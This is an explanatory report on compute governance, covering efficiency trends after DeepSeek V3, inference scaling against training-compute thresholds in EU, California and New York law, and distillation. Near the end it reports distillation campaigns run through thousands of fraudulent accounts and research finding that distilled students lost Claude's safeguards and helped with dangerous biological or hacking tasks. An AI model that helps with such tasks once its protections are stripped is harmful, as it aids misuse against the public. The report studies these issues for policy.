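Amodei thought V3's low training cost was in line with the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so by then an equally good model should have cost three or four times less. He judged V3 to be weaker, by an amount worth another factor of two, and concluded that a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. V3's $5.6 million is consistent with this trend if Sonnet cost up to about $45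 million. Amodei runs a competitor to DeepSeek, and because he gave no exact figure for Sonnet, nobody outside Anthropic can check the calculation.

Judging by public compute estimates, whether V3 beat the efficiency trend depends on the model chosen for comparison. V3 used about a sixth of the compute in Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a model as capable as GPT-4 should have needed about a seventh by then. V3 was better than GPT-4, since it matched the successor model GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests, but a trend somewhat above threefold a year would explain the difference.

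V3 beat Llama 3.1-405B in DeepSeek's tests with less than a tenth of the compute. It came out only five months later, and even a sixfold yearly improvement in efficiency would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about two in that time. The gap was larger most likely because Meta had stayed with a dense design after other developers had moved to mixture-of-experts, so it owes as much to Llama's design as to V3's.

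Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay in its newsletter, gives an example of how badly estimating efficiency gains from a pair of models can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that monthly rate over a year would give an improvement of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 millionfold.

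V3 was probably very good engineering that continued an existing trend of falling costs. What was new, as Amodei stressed, was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected reduction.

### How fast does efficiency improve?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months (95 percent interval, 5 to 14 months), or fallen by nearly two-thirds a year. The study covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, correcting for that assumption might make the rate up to nine times slower.

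*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which shares a lead author with the 2024 study, separates methods from scale with a simple equation:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, b is the quality of its methods, and k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained each family with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year. That result is sensitive to k. Using each Llama family alone gives rates of 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and the combined uncertainty ranges from no improvement to fiftyfold.

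The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and counts improvements in post-training. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. Across these lines, the compute required falls 16-fold a year at the median and 60-fold in an average weighted by the author's judgement. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

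This measures "catch-up" progress, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Each line is based on only a few models, and later models may score higher partly because they were trained for the tests. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, criticised the analysis but agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

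OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a well-known test of general knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year, based on this and similar models. Its essay gives a best guess of 10-fold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, but warns that this guess might change from one day to the next.

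### Do the gains need scale?

These estimates all assume that efficiency improves with time. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether it depends instead on the amount of compute. They removed recent improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains together suggested a 21.7-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM, the kind of network language researchers used before 2017. The measured gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements' effects partly overlapped.

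The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extending the curves to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The Transformer and the discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they were trained on accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes help developers with large compute budgets much more than those with small ones.

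If this is right, much of what looks like steady invention is the growing benefit of a couple of old inventions, and a developer that cannot scale up will get little of that benefit. The evidence is thin, though. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the curves extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The experiments also leave out better training data, which Epoch's essay considers a major cause of recent gains. Such data include text written by stronger models, such as the R1 answers on which DeepSeek trained several small models. The Llama families are also evidence against the claim, because the newest gained least from extra compute, and *Rosetta Stone* could not explain why.

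### Who gains from better methods?

One way to read DeepSeek's success is that efficiency gains spread capability. When the compute needed to train a model of a given quality falls sixfold each year, more and more developers can train one, including those whom export controls were meant to hold back.

But the same methods also work for developers with plenty of chips. In the equation above, b is the same for two developers with equally good methods, so their capabilities differ only by k times the logarithm of the ratio of their compute. An improvement that everyone adopts raises both and leaves the gap unchanged. With k at 0.168, a tenfold advantage in compute adds 0.39 units of capability. The best models have been improving by 0.55 units a year, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about eight months behind. If new methods help more at larger scale, as Gundlach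 and colleagues believe, the gap grows.

Amodei made the second argument. When an improvement halves the cost of a given result, he wrote, companies spend more on training, because a better model is worth so much to them that "any cost gains are more than eaten up almost immediately". He expected AI that surpasses nearly all people at nearly everything to need millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027. In his view, the controls could never have stopped DeepSeek from getting tens of thousands. He also denied that scarcity was the main reason for DeepSeek's inventiveness, since he guessed that it had a third to half as many chips as the big American companies.

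Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to do more with limited computing. Hwang had worried about this in 2018. The V3 report offers some support, since much of the engineering it describes deals with slow communication between chips, where the H800 is weaker than the H100. But nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with an unlimited supply of chips. American companies look for the same kind of savings without facing export controls, and DeepSeek had already used mixture-of-experts and compressed attention in its previous model.

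Even if Brookings is right about the cause, the controls did not necessarily narrow the gap. DeepSeek published its methods, so its American competitors could use them on far more chips. A developer short of compute may also depend on others for the biggest ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past research, which found that the most valuable advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. If that pattern holds, developers with few chips would do best when those with many publish their research, and American companies now publish much less than they did.

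### What happens to a fixed limit

The table applies the two middle estimates, threefold and sixfold a year, to a fixed limit. The last column shows how much compute a developer would have needed at the start to match what a run of V3's size, 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, achieves later.

| Years later | Yearly gain | What took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes | What took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes | A V3-sized run is worth |
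|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3× | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1 | 6× | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 3× | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 6× | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 | 3× | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
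| 3 | 6× | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 7.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The compute needed for a capability that first appears at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP falls below the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> after about 25 months at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. A regulator who wants to catch every model with a given dangerous ability would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would soon be regulating universities and small companies. Watching only the largest developers would instead require raising it, because the largest training runs have been growing fivefold a year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the smallest numbers in the table are probably too low, because methods that work best at large scale would help less as the amount of compute shrinks.

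The same calculation applies to a fixed limit on chips. A developer held to a tenth of the leader's compute, with access to the same methods, would reach the leader's present level in the same 15 to 25 months, but the leader would have advanced by then. If the leader's training runs keep growing fivefold a year while the other developer's do not grow, a tenfold advantage in compute becomes 50-fold after one year and 250-fold after two. Denying chips can therefore preserve a lead for as long as the leader keeps buying more of them, but it only delays the other developer from reaching a particular capability by a year or two.

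## Inference-time reasoning and rules based on training runs

Better training methods are one way around a limit on training compute. Whoever runs a finished model can also raise its performance by using more compute on each task, but a rule that counts only training operations leaves out that compute. If extra inference can replace enough training, a model well below a legal threshold could perform like one well above it.

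### How a model spends more on one task

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to let the model write more. A reasoning model writes text called a chain of thought before it answers, where it can check its steps or start again when an approach fails. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a chain ten times as long takes roughly ten times the compute.

A user can also run the model on the same problem many times and keep the best answer. This works very well when answers are easy to check, as when automatic tests can show whether a computer program works. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated that in such cases a million times more inference could make up for a thousandfold cut in training compute. When answers are hard to check, they estimated that extra inference could make up for at most a tenfold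 cut, which would take about 28 times more inference.

Game-playing programs use search, which means exploring many possible continuations before choosing a move. Villalobos and Atkinson tested whether search could replace training in programs that play the board game Hex. For weak programs, about 40 times more search made up for a tenfold cut in training. Programs near perfect play needed plenty of both, so one could no longer replace the other.

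*Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, cautions that gains from inference compute are not guaranteed and depend on the task and on the method of searching or checking. (*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that a well-chosen inference budget can let a small model beat a larger one on hard reasoning tasks.)

### From OpenAI's charts to controlled tests

OpenAI made the idea famous in September 2024, when it announced o1 with two charts of the model's scores on a difficult mathematics test. One showed the score rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, the other with the compute used for answering. Three months later, its o3 model did very well on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reproduces an ARC-AGI chart on which the scores of OpenAI's models keep rising as the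 cost per task grows a thousandfold, and notes that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. The chart compares several models, though, so some of the rise must come from differences in training.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Working mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, they gave six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026 the same tools, instructions and budgets. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was correct. When the text grew too long for the model to read at once, the model summarised it and continued from the summary.

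The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that evaluators normally use and the budget in the study.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Increase | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 |
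| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 |

HealthBench shows the clearest plateau. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget several hundred times made almost no difference. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the limit. Its figure in the last column is similar to HealthBench's, but the study raised the TerminalBench budget by only 1.4 times. All ten models tested on a related set of hacking challenges were also still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while most of the newer ones kept gaining, although the study used only 12 of its problems and the gain varied widely between models.

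These scores count any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Only a user who can recognise the right answer gets the full benefit. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the models received feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but much less so for open-ended expert questions.

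Splitting a budget among ten separate attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 percent, with a question again counted as correct if any attempt was right. On FrontierMath, the same split added only 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse than they had with one long attempt.

Scores on easier tests level off with much less compute. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 models and finds that scores on two sets of simpler mathematics problems levelled off below 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Models also may not use the extra tokens they are allowed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a trial that raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on 1,319 questions. The model used an average of about three more tokens per question, corrected no wrong answers and got one more wrong.

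A plateau on an ordinary test may only mean that the model is close to full marks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This measure has no upper limit, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites an analysis by Ord that found sharply diminishing returns from inference on this measure too.

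### How much training does inference replace?

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examined the effect of training compute, which McFadyen and colleagues did not set out to vary. It sorted public test results by estimated training compute and by tokens used. In every half-year period, scores flattened as token use grew. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

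He compared how many tokens models of different sizes needed to score 70 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, though he states a factor of about 25. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate that 10 to 100 times more inference replaces a tenfold increase in training.

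Tokens are only a rough measure of compute because smaller models use fewer operations per token. If the models with a tenth of the training compute had about a third of the parameters, 14 times as many tokens would take only four or five times as many operations. Substituting inference for training would then take less compute than the token counts suggest.

The best-scoring models in each group of Ruiloba Portilla's comparison come from different companies and dates, so better methods may explain part of the apparent effect of compute. His data also leave out repeated sampling. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison because they came out on the same day. The larger model, with nine times the training compute, scored higher on every test at every budget. It gained five times as much from each increase in tokens on SciCode, a scientific programming test,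 but the smaller model gained more on another test.

### What the thresholds trigger

Four sets of rules have used a compute threshold to decide which models or developers to cover.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Under review in early 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Reports to the government | Rescinded |
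| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Public transparency reports and incident reports; more for large companies | First official review due by January 1, 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Public transparency reports; safety protocols for large companies | Amended in March 2026, in effect from January 1, 2027 |

The law presumes that a model above the European threshold poses systemic risk. Its developer must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Article 51, as published at ai-act-law.eu, also lets the European Commission change the threshold as technology develops, without a new law.

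Governments have mostly pressed for a higher threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted to spare their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision along with a procedure for developers to rebut the presumption. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. A higher threshold would spare these companies paperwork, but it would also let more models that make up for less training with more inference stay below it.

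California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training run, toward its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Training a model to reason therefore brings it closer to the threshold, but using the finished model doesn't. Every developer of a model above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

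New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models that developers had trained on the outputs of such models at a cost of more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The March 2026 amendment kept the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold but no longer covered models on the basis that they were trained on another model's outputs, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. It also replaced the spending test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends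 the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### A small model with 10,000 times more inference

Ord's example is a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. He suggests that with 10,000 times more inference it might perform like a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

Ord uses Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate that ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. A ten-thousandfold increase in inference is four tenfold steps. At the lower rate, this is worth 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, times more training, so the model matches one trained with about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At the higher rate, it is worth 10<sup>4</sup> times more, so the model matches one trained with 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Ord's own figure lies between the two. Even the lower result is about eight times the European threshold, though it falls slightly short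 of California's.

This arithmetic assumes that the exchange continues through all four steps. Villalobos and Atkinson expected it to stop much earlier on most tasks. The last column below applies their limits to Ord's model.

| Kind of task | Useful extra inference | Training compute it replaces | A 10<sup>24</sup> model matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10–100× | About 10× | About 10<sup>25</sup> |
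| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that divide into easier parts | 100–1,000× | About 100× | About 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Many cheap attempts with a cheap check | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× | 10<sup>27</sup>–10<sup>28</sup> |

Only tasks of the last kind reach Ord's 10<sup>27</sup>, and they need at least ten times the inference he assumed. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen such large exchanges only in programming and formal mathematics. But they wrote before reasoning models existed, and the limits have probably moved since. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown, and the hacking results at 50 million tokens show no plateau.

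Ord recognises the plateaus, and his claims have become more cautious. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, February 2025) warned that inference scaling would "derail" governance based on training-compute thresholds. By October he thought it could "potentially undermine" the thresholds, but he argued against abandoning them. Large models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training compute. The gpt-oss pair supports this argument, although training compute predicts capability less reliably across companies, as the comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Grok 3 showed.

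A threshold can therefore still identify most of the leading models. It is much worse at identifying every model that could do a particular kind of harm, because a person who needs only a few answers can use a great deal of inference on each. DeepSeek's V3, with its 37 billion active parameters, takes about 7.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Using ten thousand times as much compute on one task would take 7.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which one H100 could perform in about 40 minutes at 30 percent of its rated speed. Real text generation is slower, but the job is still small. Doing the same for ten million tasks would take more than twice the compute that DeepSeek used to train V3.

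### More inference for customers

Ord thinks that inference scaling would slow the spread of a new model because it would make serving many people more expensive. If each task takes 100 times more compute, a company can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. Anyone who wanted to use stolen or freely published weights widely would also have to pay for the inference, so the weights would be worth less to them.

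Training works best with all the chips in one place, while a company can divide inference among many smaller sites. Ord concludes that watching the largest data centres would reveal less, and that chip export controls and rules requiring cloud companies to know their customers would probably become less effective too.

The conclusion about export controls seems too strong. Inference also needs chips, which have been in short supply. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. A country with few chips could devote enormous amounts of compute to a handful of important tasks, but it couldn't do so across a whole economy. Export controls would still limit how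 widely it used AI, even if they no longer kept it from achieving the best performance.

### More inference inside the company

A developer can also use extra inference to train the next model. The developer lets a model reason at length, keeps the best answers and trains a new model to produce answers of that quality directly. It can then repeat the process with the new model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

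DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in this way, in repeated rounds. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself, using search to choose its moves, and then learned to predict the moves that search had chosen. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search its rating was still 3,055, about the level of a professional. Repeated training had therefore built professional-level play into the network itself, and search during play added about 2,100 points.

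It is unclear whether this would work as well for language models. Go has definite winners, whereas a developer often can't check automatically whether an essay or a plan is good. In October 2025 Ord said that no company had yet been seen to succeed with the full loop, though OpenAI had reportedly trained o3 on answers from o1. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe the loop in his data either, but he found that the inference it needs was becoming cheap. The cost of running one standard set of tests at a given level of performance was falling by a median of 73-fold a year. Averages weighted by the precision of each trend ranged from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, depending on whether he left out the lowest performance level, where o1 distorted the trend. It is therefore more certain that the cost was falling than how fast.

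According to Ord, the EU's rules count inference of this kind as training compute, so it pushes a model over the threshold. He is concerned about secrecy, because the European duties begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, and the company could use a much better model internally for months before that. Governments would then be judging the state of AI by older models.

California's law partly covers this case. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and these summaries stay confidential. The law's definition of training compute includes the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but it is unclear whether it also includes operations used to generate training data.

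### Repairs and their costs

SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions, to consider whether developers can find out before training if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A threshold based on a fixed number of training operations does fairly well on all three, which is a large part of its appeal. Each of the proposed changes does less well on at least one.

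One option is to add a lower threshold for reasoning models. Ord suggests covering every model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of pre-training, plus any model above a smaller figure, such as 10<sup>24</sup>, that its developer has trained to use a lot of inference. That would cover DeepSeek's R1. But regulators would have to define "a lot". Developers also now routinely train models to reason, so the lower threshold might soon become the only one that matters.

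MIRI's proposed international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for everyone and require approval and oversight above 10<sup>22</sup>. Limits this low leave some room for a model to improve through inference before it becomes dangerous, and Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote his analysis as a MIRI fellow, thinks thresholds should allow for such improvement. Such limits would have major drawbacks. The agreement would have prohibited V3, and governments would have to supervise far more developers than they do now.

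Regulators could instead test what models can do. In the EU, Article 51, as reproduced by Prighter, already lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute. The Commission hasn't made this route a priority. An internal plan for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). California would need to change its law to designate models this way.

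Testing also happens late, since a developer can't know the result before it has trained the model. McFadyen and colleagues found that the result also depends on the budget. A test with a small budget understates the abilities of newer models most, because much of their advantage appears only when they have time to solve harder problems. The EU's code of practice requires developers to take inference into account, but large budgets are expensive. The limits in the British study allowed up to 30 billion tokens per model on SWE-Bench Pro, although most attempts ended well before their limit.

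In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Ord thinks the problem of secret internal models strengthens their case. Such a rule could require a large AI company to disclose what its best systems can do, regardless of whether it sells them or how it divides its compute between training and inference. Revenue is also easier to verify than computing operations. But a rule for large companies could miss a dangerous model built by a small one. California's legislature acknowledged this risk when it wrote that further laws might be needed for developers behind the frontier.

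The revenue tests in California and New York do not solve the inference problem, because a company must also meet the compute threshold. A company with billions in revenue falls outside both laws if it keeps every model below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. So does a company that runs someone else's model with 10,000 times the usual inference. Under New York's law, firms that only use or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

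## Distillation: copying capability without the original training compute

A developer can also improve a model through distillation, which means training it (the "student") on the outputs of a stronger model (the "teacher"). The developer needs only enough access to send the teacher questions, not its weights or the chips that trained it. Companies routinely distil their own models to make small, cheap versions for customers. Distillation is difficult for compute governance when the student's developer cannot buy the chips that trained the teacher.

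### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer first collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. It saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them, and throws out the bad ones. It then trains the student further on this text, a step called fine-tuning, so that the student learns to predict the teacher's output token by token. A teacher can also write tasks or grade attempts for the student's reinforcement learning.

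Distillation saves compute in large part by avoiding the sparse feedback that Ord saw as the weakness of reinforcement learning. A student model that copies a worked solution gets feedback on every token, and the teacher model has already done the trial and error.

DeepSeek made a set of students from its reasoning model R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it fine-tuned those based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. If these averaged 5,000 tokens each (a guess, which could be well off), one pass through them with the largest student, which has 32 billion parameters, took:

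6 × (32 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (4 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 7.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP

Thirty H100s running at 30 percent of their rated speed could do that in a day. But distillation replaced only the last stage of training here. The student had to be a decent language model already, and Alibaba had paid for the pre-training. If Alibaba pre-trained its 32-billion-parameter model on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, that took about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than 3,000 times as much as the last stage.

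### Students against models that learn alone

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, on mathematics, programming and science problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled version did better on every test. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives average scores of 71.55 for the distilled model and 58.45 for the one trained by reinforcement learning alone. It also cites a much closer result from the French company Mistral, whose 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.71 after distillation and 58.91 after reinforcement learning.

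The size of the advantage evidently depends on how good the reinforcement learning is. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen model trained with stronger reinforcement learning averaged 93.6 percent, while a version of the same model distilled from R1 averaged 91.4 percent. A developer with good methods and enough chips can apparently do without a teacher model, at least on problems with checkable answers.

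Distillation may give a student model abilities that it would not have found alone. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, so even a model that succeeded once in 200 tries was credited with the ability. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning could not take a model beyond what it could already do by this measure. But a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 solved clearly more problems than the original model, however many attempts both had. The paper studied only this one distilled model closely, so the distillation result may not be general.

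Weaker evidence suggests that student models can sometimes surpass their teachers. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that scored 82.0 percent on a set of logic puzzles after 125 steps of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the original model on the improved model's answers brought it to 78.8 percent without reinforcement learning, or 82.0 percent when it was allowed longer answers. Another 25 steps of reinforcement learning raised the student's score to 84.4 percent. The teacher may have been limited to shorter answers, so the student's lead is uncertain, but the student needed far fewer steps. On a mathematics test, fine-tuning on 496 examples was enough for a student to match Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of the model.

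*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that as the teacher model gets larger, the student's results first improve and then get worse, because a small network has trouble imitating a much more capable one. It cites earlier work in which the best teacher size rose roughly in proportion to the student's size. A developer that can only afford to train small models would therefore benefit less from the strongest teachers.

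Safeguards seem to transfer badly through distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes company research in which the protections built into Claude did not carry over to distilled models, which helped with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the copied answers contained little on those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for either finding.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say happened

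OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 came out, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it sent a memo to the US House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. OpenAI said Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning to a longer process that includes large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

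Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
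| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | – |

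At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one request per account every 100 seconds. The September counts total about 190 million, twelve times the February total, but the periods differ and Anthropic had probably become better at spotting such traffic.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and technical infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other firms. Account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

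These counts come from the company's own logs, which nobody independent has checked. They are also a poor measure of how much text ended up in training. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and gave them its answers, so part of the traffic served users. Resellers also mix requests from several companies. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts it had linked to Alibaba.

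Even perfect logs of who asked Claude what would not show how much the models trained on its answers improved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, the company could not quantify them precisely. Anthropic also has an interest in how large the gains are judged to be. As Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes, it has consistently supported export restrictions, and a rival's success is easier to reconcile with those restrictions if it came from copying than if it was achieved independently.

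### Washington's statements and the replies

The American government took up the accusations in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that entities "principally based in China" were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He said the copied products could appear comparable to the originals on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, but did not reproduce their full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The day before the memo, a House committee had advanced a bill to create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

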